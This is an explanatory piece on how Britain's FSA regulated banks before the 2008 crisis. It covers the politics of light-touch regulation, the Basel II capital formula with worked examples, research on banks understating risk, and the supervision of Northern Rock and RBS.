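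McCarthy protested in a letter. Accountancy Age's *FSA slams Blair over criticism* quotes him calling the remarks "damaging to our influence". By William Black's account, he pointed to how lightly the FSA supervised banks, comparing two similar ones. American regulators had about 30 full-time staff inside Citigroup, plus specialists. The FSA had a team of six for HSBC, none of whom worked on it full time or had a desk there. McCarthy added that enforcement cases had fallen by two-thirds in three years, and that the FSA aimed to make markets work and "so to avoid the need for regulatory intervention".

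William Black is hostile to the FSA, but the FSA's own report confirms the team of six and the purpose of the comparison. It also says that the FSA's board saw the letter and did not object to its argument. McCarthy offered thin staffing as proof of good regulation. The FSA assigned a similar number of people to RBS, and by 2011 it considered that level "severely deficient". "Light touch" seems a fair description of how the FSA staffed supervision of its largest banks, whatever it called its approach.

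The FSA first refused a freedom of information request for the letter, then released it with two sentences removed. On 27 September 2007, the Information Commissioner allowed the FSA to withhold those two sentences (ICO, *Financial Services Authority*, 2007).

Competition with New York added to the pressure. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which imposed costly new duties on companies and their auditors, and British ministers saw an opportunity to attract business. The FSA's report quotes a speech of 14 June 2006 in which Balls said that nothing should put at risk "a light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime". That September he promised a law to protect it. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange were both interested in buying the London Stock Exchange, and Accountancy Age's *UK to block Sarbox threat with legislation* describes months of anxiety that an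 American owner would bring American rules with it. Parliament gave the FSA power to veto such rules, with support from all parties.

By April 2007, Balls was calling regulation a "competitive advantage" and citing a survey that ranked Britain's system well ahead of New York's (*Speech By The Economic Secretary To The Treasury, Ed Balls MP*, 2007). McCarthy thought commentators in both countries were wrong to assume that London and New York could gain only at each other's expense.

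Turner gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 25 February 2009, according to UK Parliament's list of witnesses. He said that before the crisis critics had called the FSA "heavy and intrusive" and pressed it to be lighter, and that politicians on both sides of the Commons had made speeches to that effect. If the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage lending in 2004, he said, people would have accused it of keeping ordinary families from owning homes. Some weeks later, his review called "light touch" a caricature. The two statements are compatible, since politicians can demand a light touch from a regulator that has plenty of rules. But in his foreword to the 2011 RBS report, Turner went further and said that the FSA's approach had responded to those demands.

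The House of Commons Treasury Committee found Turner's account plausible but did not accept it as an excuse, because the FSA was an independent body with powers from Parliament and "did not need permission from politicians to regulate financial institutions properly". The FSA's 2011 report in effect replied that if its leaders had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced extensive complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness. That may well be right, but they never proposed these measures, so nobody knows whether they could have overcome the opposition.

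The political pressure is also difficult to separate from the FSA's own beliefs. Its board members told the review that they too had thought the financial system was becoming safer, a belief that would have discouraged tougher supervision even without pressure from ministers. Under the same government, the FSA made major changes to the prudential supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, after the near-collapse of Equitable Life. It could cite that recent and embarrassing failure to justify the changes, and Blair had not yet made his speech. Still, the case suggests that the FSA could be strict about solvency when it believed the danger was real.

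Blair's theory that regulators always err on the side of caution did not hold for banks. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave the committee a reason. During a boom, lenders, borrowers and nearly every politician want the lending to continue, so a regulator who objects will be unpopular. The blame for missing a danger comes years later, perhaps when someone else is in charge. The committee wanted supervisors to have some automatic tools to slow a boom, so that they would not have to prove each time that a crash was coming.

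King expected the FSA to find intrusive supervision much easier for the next ten years, until banks forgot the crisis. Ministers' priorities have since moved back towards growth. On Christmas Eve 2024, the Prime Minister and two senior colleagues wrote to Britain's main regulators asking for ideas to support growth (Salem, 2025, *How the FCA Can Do More to Back Growth*). The Chancellor had said the month before that efforts to eliminate risk-taking had "gone too far".

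## Letting banks calculate their own capital requirements

The FSA relied on banks' own judgment most directly in its capital rules. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the 8% minimum stayed fixed, but a bank with the FSA's permission set its own risk weights by estimating how many borrowers would default and how much it would lose when they did.

The first Basel accord gave residential mortgages a flat risk weight of 50%. A loan for a third of a house's value required as much capital per pound lent as a loan for nearly all of it, which gave banks a reason to prefer riskier loans at higher interest rates. Basel II tied capital more closely to risk and let banks measure much of that risk themselves.

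### From default rates to capital

A bank using the approach groups similar loans and estimates three numbers for each group. The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers who will default in an average year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank will fail to recover, for example after selling the borrower's house. The exposure at default is the amount borrowers will owe when they default.

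Take £100bn of mortgages with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 10%. In an average year, £1bn of loans default and the bank loses a tenth of that, or £100m. Banks are supposed to cover this expected loss from the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Capital is for the much worse years. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee set out the formula that turns the bank's estimates into a capital requirement. For mortgages and other retail loans it is:

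K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

risk weight = 12.5 × K

- K is the capital required for each pound lent. Multiplying it by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, converts it into a risk weight.
- PD and LGD are the bank's estimates. The LGD has to reflect a downturn, when repossessed houses sell for less.
- ρ (rho) is the asset correlation, which measures how far borrowers' fortunes depend on the economy they share. The Committee fixed it at 0.15 for residential mortgages.
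- 0.999 is the confidence level. In theory, losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in a thousand years.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the probability that a variable following a standard bell curve falls below a particular number. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because the variable falls below −2.33 one time in a hundred.

In the formula, each borrower has a financial position that depends partly on the economy and partly on personal luck, and the borrower defaults if that position falls below a threshold. With a PD of 1%, the threshold is −2.33. If the economy has its worst year in a thousand, which is 3.09 on the same scale, multiplying 3.09 by the square root of 0.15 gives 1.20, which raises the threshold to −1.13. Dividing by the square root of 0.85 gives −1.23, and Φ(−1.23) is about 11%.

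So in this terrible year, 11% of borrowers default instead of 1%. The bank loses a tenth of what they owe, or 1.1% of its total mortgage lending. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.1% leaves a capital requirement of 1.0%.

| Method for £100bn of mortgages | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weight under the first accord | 50% | £4.0bn |
| Bank's estimates, PD of 1% and LGD of 10% | 12.5% | £1.0bn |
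| Bank's estimates, PD of 0.5% and LGD of 10% | 7.8% | £0.62bn |

Basel II also multiplied the risk-weighted assets from these calculations by a scaling factor of 1.06, which raises the last two capital figures to about £1.06bn and £0.66bn. The Basel Committee intended such a factor to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged while still giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches, so it intended some reduction for banks that used their own estimates.

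The fall from £4bn to £1bn could be justified, since good mortgages may be much safer than the flat weight implied. The last row of the table is more worrying, because halving the estimated PD cuts the requirement by 38% even though the loans haven't changed. Halving the estimated LGD would cut it by 50%, but the example already uses 10%, the lowest LGD that Basel II allowed for residential mortgages.

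It is also hard to prove that a PD of 0.5% is too low. A bank may have records of several hundred thousand mortgages, but if they all come from ten prosperous years, it has no record of how its borrowers behave in a recession. The Financial Services Authority's Turner Review recommended that banks use default probabilities averaged over the whole economic cycle, instead of ones that reflected current conditions.

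### What the supervisors fixed

Banks supplied estimates, but supervisors wrote the formula and set the correlation and the confidence level. The Basel Committee chose a confidence level of 99.9% partly to allow for errors in those estimates, so the implied rate of one failure in a thousand years was never meant literally.

Yet even the correlation for mortgages came partly from banks. The Committee took large banks' internal calculations of how much capital they needed and worked backwards to find the correlations that would produce roughly the same answers. It also used historical loss data from supervisors in the G10 group of rich countries as a check that did not depend on banks' opinions.

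The formula is also simplified in that a loan needs the same capital whatever else the bank owns. The Committee wanted this because taking account of each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks, which did not include specialised lenders such as those that lent mainly against British houses. It expected supervisors to deal with less diversified banks through the second pillar of Basel II, the review of each bank's overall capital.

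The FSA could have used the second pillar to replace some of the capital that the new formula removed, but it told the industry in May 2007 that it would not "claw back reductions" caused by the move to Basel II. In its 2011 report on RBS, the FSA concluded that it had not made full use of the second pillar to raise capital across the banking sector.

### How the FSA approved a model

Legally, approval was a waiver that changed the main capital rule for the bank that applied. A committee of FSA officials decided on each application after supervisors and risk specialists reviewed it. A large bank might have dozens or hundreds of systems for rating its loans, so the specialists examined a few important ones in depth and treated them as a guide to the rest. They also looked at the bank's stress tests and how well its senior managers understood the models.

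The RBS report identified no application that the FSA had rejected outright. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it sounds, because the FSA could attach conditions to its approval, and it did so for every bank moving to the advanced version of the approach. Banks had to meet some of these conditions before using their models, but the FSA gave itself until the end of 2008 to check that they had, a year after RBS and others could start using the results. The report called this a shortcoming.

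One safeguard was the "use test", which required a bank to run its business, including its planning, on the same risk estimates it used to calculate its capital. A bank that set its default estimates unrealistically low would then make bad lending decisions and lose money. In early 2005, supervisors worried that RBS might fail this test, though they thought its position improved from 2006. The FSA approved RBS's models in 2007, with conditions, for use from 1 January 2008.

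Further visits in early 2008 raised serious concerns about some of the models. RBS had meanwhile assumed in its capital plan that the FSA would approve changes cutting its risk-weighted assets by £62bn, which at 8% would have reduced its capital requirement by about £5bn. The approval did not arrive in time, which was one reason RBS's capital ratio fell unexpectedly that spring. In April the FSA's executive committee took the decision itself and approved the changes only in part. By then everyone involved knew RBS was short of capital.

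RBS also had to submit its own assessment of how much capital it needed overall. It used a 96% confidence level, at which losses would be expected to exceed capital once in 25 years, while other banks almost always used between 99.5% and 99.9%. When supervisors asked RBS to recalculate at 99.9%, its estimate of the capital it needed on top of the basic minimum rose from £4bn to £7.1bn.

The FSA decided not to impose the full £7.1bn. Supervisors thought the figure was disproportionate because it was much higher than for similar banks and far above RBS's existing requirement. One of them wrote that so large an increase would take "some explaining" after the FSA had underestimated the risks under the first accord. The FSA instead set a smaller, temporary addition to encourage RBS to improve its work. The 2011 report describes this decision as reasonable at the time and expresses doubt that the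 extra £3.1bn would have saved the bank. Still, the FSA had found that RBS's self-assessment was very low and had a better estimate, but did not require RBS to hold the full amount.

### Northern Rock's approval and dividend

Northern Rock received its approval on 29 June 2007. In its half-year results on 25 July, quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), the bank credited "the benefits of Basle II" for a 30% increase in the interim dividend. It planned to raise its regular payout from around 40% of underlying earnings to 50%, and to return more capital to shareholders by buying back shares. It also intended to reduce its "capital hungry assets", which would free still more capital.

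Northern Rock raised its dividend by 30%, while its underlying pre-tax profit rose by about 20%. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*, which gave these figures, also reported that the bank expected profit growth to slow as its funding costs rose. Seven weeks after the results, Northern Rock announced emergency support from the Bank of England.

Alliance & Leicester, the first British bank to receive approval for its models, also said it expected its capital requirement to fall, according to the Risk.net news item *Alliance and Leicester to operate under Basel II rules*.

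The dividend did not bring down Northern Rock. Property Week put it at about £60m when MPs objected to the payment after the rescue, and the bank soon cancelled it. Customers had already withdrawn billions. In its *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, the Treasury Committee blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" that depended too heavily on borrowing from financial markets. The internal ratings-based formula estimates losses from borrowers who default, and was never designed to measure the risk that a bank's own lenders might withdraw their money.

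On the day of the announcement, McCarthy could therefore say that Northern Rock was solvent and "meets all capital requirements" (*UK's Financial Services Authority Statement On Northern Rock PLC And Market Conditions*, Mondo Visione, 2007). However, a Property Week summary of a Times story says that the bank had breached capital rules six months before its collapse without telling shareholders, despite reporting a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007. If so, the FSA approved its model only a few months after the breach.

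The approval shows how a bank may respond to a lower capital requirement. Northern Rock could have kept the spare capital to protect against mistakes in a model it had only just begun to use. Instead, it promised that capital to shareholders while its funding was already becoming more expensive.

### The records behind the estimates

A bank estimates default rates from its own records, and Northern Rock's published arrears figures were wrong. Its reputation depended partly on having few customers behind with their payments, and staff in its debt management unit felt pressure to report an arrears rate of half the industry average. From 2005, if a court had granted a possession order but the bank had not yet taken the house, they counted the loan as neither in arrears nor repossessed.

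By January 2007 there were 1,917 of them. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010) to David Jones, who became the bank's finance director in February 2007, including them would have raised the reported arrears rate from 0.42% to 0.68%. The industry average was 0.89%, so Northern Rock would still have looked better than its competitors, but by a much smaller margin.

Staff also misused a procedure called capitalisation, in which the bank adds missed payments to the outstanding loan and stops counting the customer as in arrears. This can be a sensible way to help a borrower who has started paying again. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2010) to Richard Barclay, the manager responsible for the unit, records an average of 6,870 manual capitalisations a month between January 2004 and March 2008. Many were legitimate, but the FSA thought a significant proportion broke the bank's policies. It could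 not work out how many because the bank had no system for recording this.

The FSA did not say that these practices had affected the bank's capital model. It also accepted that the bank's financial statements and provisions for bad debts were accurate, so the bank evidently had correct information somewhere. The case is still a warning about self-assessed regimes, because specialists can check a formula carefully without noticing that people elsewhere in the firm have a target for the numbers going into it.

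### RBS's 2% capital ratio

At the end of 2007, RBS reported total capital of 11.2% of its risk-weighted assets, and tier 1 capital, the better-quality part, of 7.3%. In a later report, the Financial Services Authority estimated that the bank's core capital ratio would have been 1.97% under the stricter definitions of Basel III. The average for its British peers was 5.7%. The Basel III minimum is 4.5%, and the largest banks need about 9.5% to pay dividends freely in normal times.

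RBS's loans still had the old flat weights at the end of 2007, the date of this calculation, because the bank did not move to Basel II until the next day. The result is therefore not proof that RBS's internal ratings had hidden its weakness.

Most of the difference came from what counted as capital. RBS's tier 1 figure included preference shares and similar instruments, which generally did not absorb losses during the crisis. The new core measure excluded them and counted ordinary shareholders' equity minus intangible assets. These assets included goodwill, the premium over book value that RBS and its partners had paid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in October 2007. On this basis RBS had £15.4bn of capital, about 2.5% of the £609bn of risk-weighted assets it had reported. The new standards also raised risk-weighted assets to £783bn, lowering the ratio to 1.97%. Much of the £15.4bn was equity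 that the partners had put into ABN AMRO, and without it the ratio would have been 0.83%.

Internal models did contribute to the second adjustment, because RBS used them for its trading business. Under rules that predated Basel II, a bank could set capital for its trading positions with a value-at-risk model, which uses past price movements to estimate a loss that the bank should rarely exceed. Unusually, RBS had permission to use such a model for asset-backed securities. In August 2007 its results began to fall well outside the model's estimates, on some days by a factor of eight. RBS's internal auditors explained that the historical data had not captured the market movements that followed. The Basel III changes for trading and related risks would have added about £156bn to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

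In December 2007 the FSA's executive committee expected Basel II to cut the big British banks' capital resources by 13% in total, and worried about how people would react when their published capital ratios fell. The banks lobbied for softer treatment on two technical points, and the FSA agreed. One concession added £0.84bn to RBS's core capital in mid-2008. The report's main criticism of Basel II was that it added complexity while leaving banks with far too little good-quality capital.

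### Whether banks understate risk when it pays

Low risk estimates before a crash may be honest mistakes. To find out whether banks bias them deliberately, researchers need cases in which the risk is similar but some banks have more to gain from a low estimate. Four groups of economists found such cases.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compared German loans assessed under banks' own models with loans that still had standard risk weights. This was possible because German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages. The banks' estimates of default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the others, even though they had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they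 reported to the regulator.

This interest-rate evidence is hard to explain as honest error. The size of the bias also matters. In the mortgage example above, an error of half a percentage point cut the capital requirement by 38%, although business loans use a different formula.

In their 2014 working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied American loans that several banks had made jointly to the same company. Each bank made its own estimate of the company's probability of default, so differences between the estimates could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. Across a whole portfolio the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on those loans by as much as 33%. Honest disagreement about a company would not explain why the lower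 estimates tended to come from banks with less capital. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans.

In trading, a bank's risk forecasts can be compared directly with its results. If its value-at-risk model is set at 99%, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its estimates more often in the next quarter. This pattern was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. Markets are also more volatile at such times, so some of the underestimates could have come from models that were slow to adjust. To distinguish this from deliberate underreporting, the researchers used a step in the Basel penalties that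 changes how much a bank gains from underreporting. The results still suggested that banks were trying to save capital.

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), by Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, is a broader but less precise study. It followed 115 banks in 21 developed countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once regulators had approved the banks' own models. The fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the Basel Committee had promised lower capital requirements to banks that adopted such models. But the fall was larger among weakly capitalised banks, and in countries where the supervisor oversaw many banks that used their own models, a pattern that better risk measurement would not obviously produce.

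The studies use different data and methods, and together they are strong evidence that some banks lowered their risk estimates when they needed capital. They don't show that every bank did so, or that Northern Rock's mortgage model was biased. A bank can also get a lower estimate without falsifying anything. The people who build a model have to choose which years of data to include and how to treat unusual cases, and if several choices are defensible, their managers may prefer the one that saves money.

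### Keeping the models but limiting their effect

The best argument for internal models is that the simple alternatives can be badly wrong about risk. If all mortgages carry the same risk weight, a reckless lender holds the same capital against each loan as a cautious one but earns more interest. Using models also makes banks collect data and think about losses systematically. The RBS report acknowledged that reviewing the models gave the FSA some insight into the bank's business that it might not otherwise have had.

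Banks' risk weights can differ without manipulation. When the Basel Committee investigated the differences in 2013, it attributed up to three-quarters of the variation for loans to real differences in what banks owned, but the remainder was still large. The Committee asked 32 banks to assess a hypothetical portfolio of loans to the same real governments, banks and companies. It found that differences in their estimates could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, though most banks were closer together than that.

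Regulators eventually kept the models but limited how far they could lower banks' capital requirements. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the current chapter on risk weights, still sets out formulas for turning banks' estimates into capital requirements, but two limits now apply alongside those formulas.

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without adjusting for how risky they are. The Turner Review, published by the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2009, recommended a limit on this ratio as a "backstop discipline" against excessive growth. Such a limit might have drawn attention to RBS, whose tangible assets rose from 25 times its tier 1 capital at the end of 2004 to 42 times at the end of 2007. At that level, a 2.4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out the capital. The FSA did not routinely look at this measure before the crisis,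 and its report on the bank's failure found no sign that it had done so for RBS.

Basel III set the minimum leverage ratio at 3%. The invented bank with £100bn of mortgages would therefore need £3bn of capital, even if its own estimates suggested £1bn or £0.62bn. The UK sets a slightly higher minimum of 3.25% for its largest banks, but excludes their central bank deposits from the calculation.

A leverage ratio has the same weakness as a flat risk weight in a more extreme form. It requires as much capital for government bonds as for speculative property loans, so a bank constrained mainly by the leverage ratio has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. This is why regulators use leverage ratios alongside risk weights rather than in place of them.

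The output floor keeps capital requirements somewhat sensitive to risk. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights that regulators set for banks without models. The first total may not fall below 72.5% of the second. Suppose the standard weight for the £100bn of mortgages is 30%, giving £30bn of risk-weighted assets. The floor is then £21.75bn, and at 8% the bank needs £1.74bn of capital. Lowering its estimated PD from 1% to 0.5% would no longer reduce that amount. In a real bank the floor applies to all the assets together, so a low figure for mortgages could still reduce the capital required if the models gave high figures for other assets.

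Basel II had included temporary floors for the first years of the new approach, based on the capital a bank would have needed under the 1988 accord. The Basel Committee expected these to become impractical over time, and left supervisors to develop other floors for individual banks. It did not agree on the permanent 72.5% floor until December 2017, ten years after Northern Rock's model approval.

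Britain has postponed the floor more than once. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed the start of the new rules by a year, to 1 January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Under that timetable, the floor begins at 60% and rises each year until it reaches 72.5% on 1 January 2030.

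## How the FSA supervised Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS

Capital models covered only part of what could go wrong at a bank. For the rest, the FSA relied on its supervisors, who met a bank's managers, read its reports and decided what needed attention. Supervisors noticed some of the most dangerous weaknesses at RBS and HBOS years before the banks failed, but they rarely met Northern Rock.

### How ARROW worked

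The FSA scored risks with a procedure called ARROW, the Advanced Risk Responsive Operating framework. Supervisors multiplied a risk's impact, the harm it could do to the FSA's objectives, by the probability that it would happen. They worked out impact mainly from regulatory returns, the statistics that firms had to submit. RBS had a high impact score throughout the years before its failure.

Probability depended much more on judgment. According to the FSA's report on RBS, supervisors considered how risky the firm's products and markets were, and then how well its controls contained those risks. They also considered its management, its culture, and the capital and liquidity it had to absorb a problem. A bank making dangerous loans could therefore get a better score if supervisors thought it had a good risk department.

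A hypothetical example shows how much depended on this judgment. A small broker with an impact of 2 and a 30% probability of trouble scores 0.6, the same as a large bank with an impact of 60 and a probability of 1%. If the bank's true probability is 5%, it should score 3. But nobody can observe that probability directly, and a supervisor who has seen ten good years has little reason to raise the estimate. The FSA sorted probabilities into bands such as Medium Low and Medium High, but supervisors still had to estimate which band a firm belonged in.

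A full assessment of a large bank could take six months. From 2006, a panel of senior staff and specialists first approved the plan. Supervisors then visited the bank, and a final panel questioned their findings and compared the bank with its competitors. The FSA sent its conclusions to the bank's board in a letter, with a risk mitigation programme. The programme listed each problem, the result the FSA wanted, the action required, the deadline and who had to act, which was usually the bank itself.

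Comparing banks with one another could not reveal a danger they all shared. None of the largest British banks reached the High band for probability until May 2008, nine months after banks became wary of lending to each other.

The FSA carried out a full assessment of each firm every one to four years, with longer gaps for firms that seemed safer. Two to three years was typical for large groups, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority. Between full assessments, supervisors could review a firm from their desks. "High impact" firms, whose problems could do the most damage, also received "close and continuous" supervision, a schedule of meetings with senior managers at which supervisors followed up old problems and looked for new ones.

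A central department at the FSA collected banks' returns on capital and liquidity, made basic checks and told supervisors if a bank had broken a limit. Supervisors did not routinely analyse the returns themselves, and the FSA did not expect them to. Supervisors got most of their information about a bank's risks from the bank.

### Northern Rock

In February 2006 an ARROW panel reviewed Northern Rock, which was funding its growth with borrowing that could disappear quickly. The panel lengthened the interval between full assessments from two years to three. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, the panel had concluded that the bank merited "the lightest touch regulatory regime". The FSA also set no risk mitigation programme for the bank. The journalist James Moore reported in *The blame game* (2008) that Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without one.

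These details come from the FSA's internal audit, which covered 1 January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The panel may not have worried partly because the FSA did not require supervisors to give it any developed financial analysis. James Moore concluded that the panel could not see how much Northern Rock's funding differed from other banks'. That is a little too generous to the panel, since Northern Rock was a listed company and panel members could have read its accounts, although the procedure did not require them to.

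Without a programme to follow up, supervisors relied mainly on meetings. They held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in more than two and a half years: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of the seven, five were on a single day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each in the same part of 2007. Those banks were bigger and had more to discuss, but that hardly explains why Northern Rock had no meetings in 2005.

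The supervisors responsible for Northern Rock also kept changing. Until June 2006, a department that dealt mainly with insurance companies supervised it. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurer, and was not grouped with other deposit-taking banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn. By the time it reached bank specialists, its business model was well established.

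The Risk.net news item *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reported that key meetings went unrecorded. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) said the auditors had not fully established what happened, because staff had departed from standard practice before the February 2006 review. It is therefore hard to say whether anyone had argued for closer supervision.

The audit identified four failings. Besides the thin staffing and weak follow-up on the bank's business model, it found that FSA managers had not properly checked the quality of their team's work and that the FSA had not fully used the information it had about the bank's risks.

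Rosemary Hilary, the FSA's director of internal audit, still supported the general framework. "The issue is principally the manner in which it has been applied," she said in the press release carried by Mondo Visione. The audit found that the supervision of Northern Rock did not reflect the FSA's general practice and was at "the extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms reviewed. That phrase implies that some other firms had milder versions of the same problems, and the auditors intended their recommendations for every high-impact firm.

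John McFall, who chaired the Treasury Committee, rejected the idea that the problem lay mostly with the supervisors, telling The Independent that it was also "a failure of the management of the FSA". The audit contains evidence for his view, since the problems it describes went beyond one team ignoring its instructions. In a passage that the FSA later quoted in its report on RBS, the auditors wrote that supervisors' analysis of returns, including those on liquidity, "was consciously de-prioritised". The FSA had expected a computer system to do this work but never introduced it. Supervisors were also short of staff and busy with Basel II.

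### RBS

RBS got a great deal more of the FSA's time. It had full ARROW assessments in 2005 and 2007, an interim review in 2006 and a risk mitigation programme throughout. The Financial Services Authority's report counted its meetings with supervisors between January 2005 and its failure in October 2008:

| Type of meeting | RBS | Average for its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled "close and continuous" meetings | 119 | 204 |
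| Other meetings | 392 | 268 |
| **Total** | **511** | **472** |

The FSA held more meetings in total with RBS than with the bank's peers, but far fewer scheduled ones. Even so, the FSA had not lost touch with RBS.

In early 2005 the team holding these meetings had only one manager and six other members to cover a group that lent, traded and sold insurance in many countries. In 2006 the FSA adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", and in February 2007 it merged the RBS team with the one for Barclays. By October 2007 the equivalent of only four and a half people worked on RBS. The one person who covered both banks' investment banking business had left that September and was not replaced until the end of April 2008. In the meantime, a colleague did the work on top of existing duties. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 people.

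The FSA team supervising RBS had no systematic way to assess whether the bank's managers were competent. It judged them largely in meetings, by their response to Basel II and the Treating Customers Fairly programme, which were then high on the FSA's agenda. Managers who did well on these seemed "helpful and competent", but a manager can run a good programme for treating customers fairly and still take far too much risk with the bank's funding.

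#### Liquidity

The FSA did have a precise rule for liquidity at large retail banks, the Sterling Stock Regime. A bank had to keep this ratio at 100% or more:

ratio = 100% × S ÷ (W − C + 5% × R)

- S is the bank's stock of sterling assets that it can readily turn into cash.
- W is the net amount of sterling wholesale funding, meaning money from banks and other large lenders, that will flow out over the next five business days.
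- C is the bank's allowable holding of sterling certificates of deposit, which are deposits that investors can trade.
- R is the total of sterling retail deposits that fall due in the same five days. The rule assumes that customers withdraw 5% of them.

Suppose a bank has £10bn of liquid sterling assets. It must repay £9bn of wholesale funding this week, holds £1bn of certificates of deposit and has £40bn of retail deposits falling due. The rule divides the liquid assets by £9bn − £1bn + £2bn (5% of the retail deposits) = £10bn, so the ratio is exactly 100% and the bank passes. If the bank also owes £30bn in dollars tomorrow and another £20bn in sterling in two weeks, the ratio is still 100%, because the rule ignored foreign currencies and anything due after five days. It also left out promises to lend to off-balance-sheet investment vehicles.

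The FSA set out these limitations in a discussion paper in October 2003. In April 2004 it decided not to consult on changes, partly because reforming the capital rules had priority. It left liquidity to international negotiations, which were slow. Guidance in the FSA's Handbook suggested that supervisors consider monitoring banks' foreign currency business separately. For most of the period before the crisis, they did not do this for RBS or other banks, although RBS relied heavily on foreign currency funding.

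RBS also failed the narrow test that did exist. From 21 April 2006 to 5 July 2007 its true ratio averaged 69%, but it reported that it was meeting the minimum because it had mistakenly counted foreign currency liquidity as sterling. Nobody noticed until RBS found the error itself and told the FSA on 9 July 2007. The rule was exact, but the FSA relied on RBS to calculate the ratio correctly.

Supervisors told senior colleagues about the mistake the same day, raised it with RBS twice more that month, read the bank's internal audit report and wrote to its treasurer in August. They accepted RBS's assurance that the mistake had not affected its overall liquidity. This may well have been true, since RBS had put real assets under the wrong heading. But the FSA's ratio did not measure overall liquidity, so supervisors had little to check the assurance against.

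The report later estimated that, at the end of August 2008, RBS had between 18% and 32% of the liquid assets it would have needed under Basel III's 30-day liquidity standard. To meet the standard, it would have needed another £125bn to £166bn of liquid assets, or less short-term borrowing. According to the report, RBS could have held out for longer if it had met the standard, but the report does not claim that this would have saved the bank.

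Supervisors paid little attention to liquidity because they, like most of the financial world, believed that lenders would desert a bank only if they doubted its solvency. The FSA and the other authorities knew that British banks as a group were relying more on wholesale funding. A paper for their joint committee in October 2006 identified two of RBS's peers as riskier, and the FSA discussed this with them but challenged RBS much less. In September 2007 the FSA began collecting figures twice a week that included foreign currencies, but once the markets had dried up RBS could do little to improve its position.

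#### Commercial property

RBS's commercial property lending is the clearest case of supervisors identifying a risk and leaving the bank to manage it. In their 2005 ARROW assessment, supervisors identified the size, concentration and growth of this lending as a key risk. They considered capping commercial lending and raising the bank's capital requirement, but rejected both because they regarded growth targets as a matter for RBS's executives and board.

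Instead, supervisors asked RBS to improve its stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in a severe recession. They became concerned that RBS's board and senior managers were making little progress in using the tests to manage risk, but did not return to the options they had rejected. The 2011 report argues that they should have.

The FSA normally showed a bank's chief executive a draft of its ARROW letter before sending the final version to the board. In 2005 RBS's chief executive proposed changes to the draft, and the report criticises supervisors for accepting two of them. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found its dialogue with RBS's executives constructive. The other may have made the FSA sound less concerned about how RBS managed the risk of its corporate lending.

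An executive had helped edit the FSA's message to the part-time directors, who are supposed to challenge executives. Supervisors had also worried that the chief executive was dominant and faced too little challenge from the board, but they closed that issue in 2006.

The FSA did little analysis of its own on the quality of the loans. RBS lost £32.5bn on loans between 2007 and 2010, with losses particularly concentrated in commercial property. Its losses on credit trading, which attracted more attention at the time, were £17.7bn. Supervisors were right to worry about the bank's lending in 2005, although they could not have known how large the losses would be.

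#### ABN AMRO

RBS told the FSA in April 2007 that it intended to lead a group of banks in a bid for ABN AMRO. ABN AMRO had not agreed to the takeover, so RBS could inspect very little beforehand. That month, ABN AMRO gave it "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS planned to pay mostly with borrowed money, much of it short-term, which would weaken its capital and make its funding more fragile.

The FSA had no duty to approve RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO and no procedure for examining a purchase of this kind. It could have set up a dedicated team, but it expected RBS's existing supervisors to handle the bid on top of their other work. They also supervised Barclays, which was bidding for ABN AMRO too. The FSA spent much of its effort deciding which country's regulator would take the lead if Barclays won. It did not examine in detail how the purchase would affect RBS's capital and liquidity before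 RBS published its offer in July.

By the autumn the FSA had looked at those questions and concluded that RBS had enough capital to manage the purchase and would run short of liquidity only in an extreme scenario, which it thought "very unlikely". Northern Rock had just run out of funding, but the report still found it reasonable that the FSA's chairman and chief executive did not step in at that late stage. Its main criticism was that the FSA should have started serious work in April.

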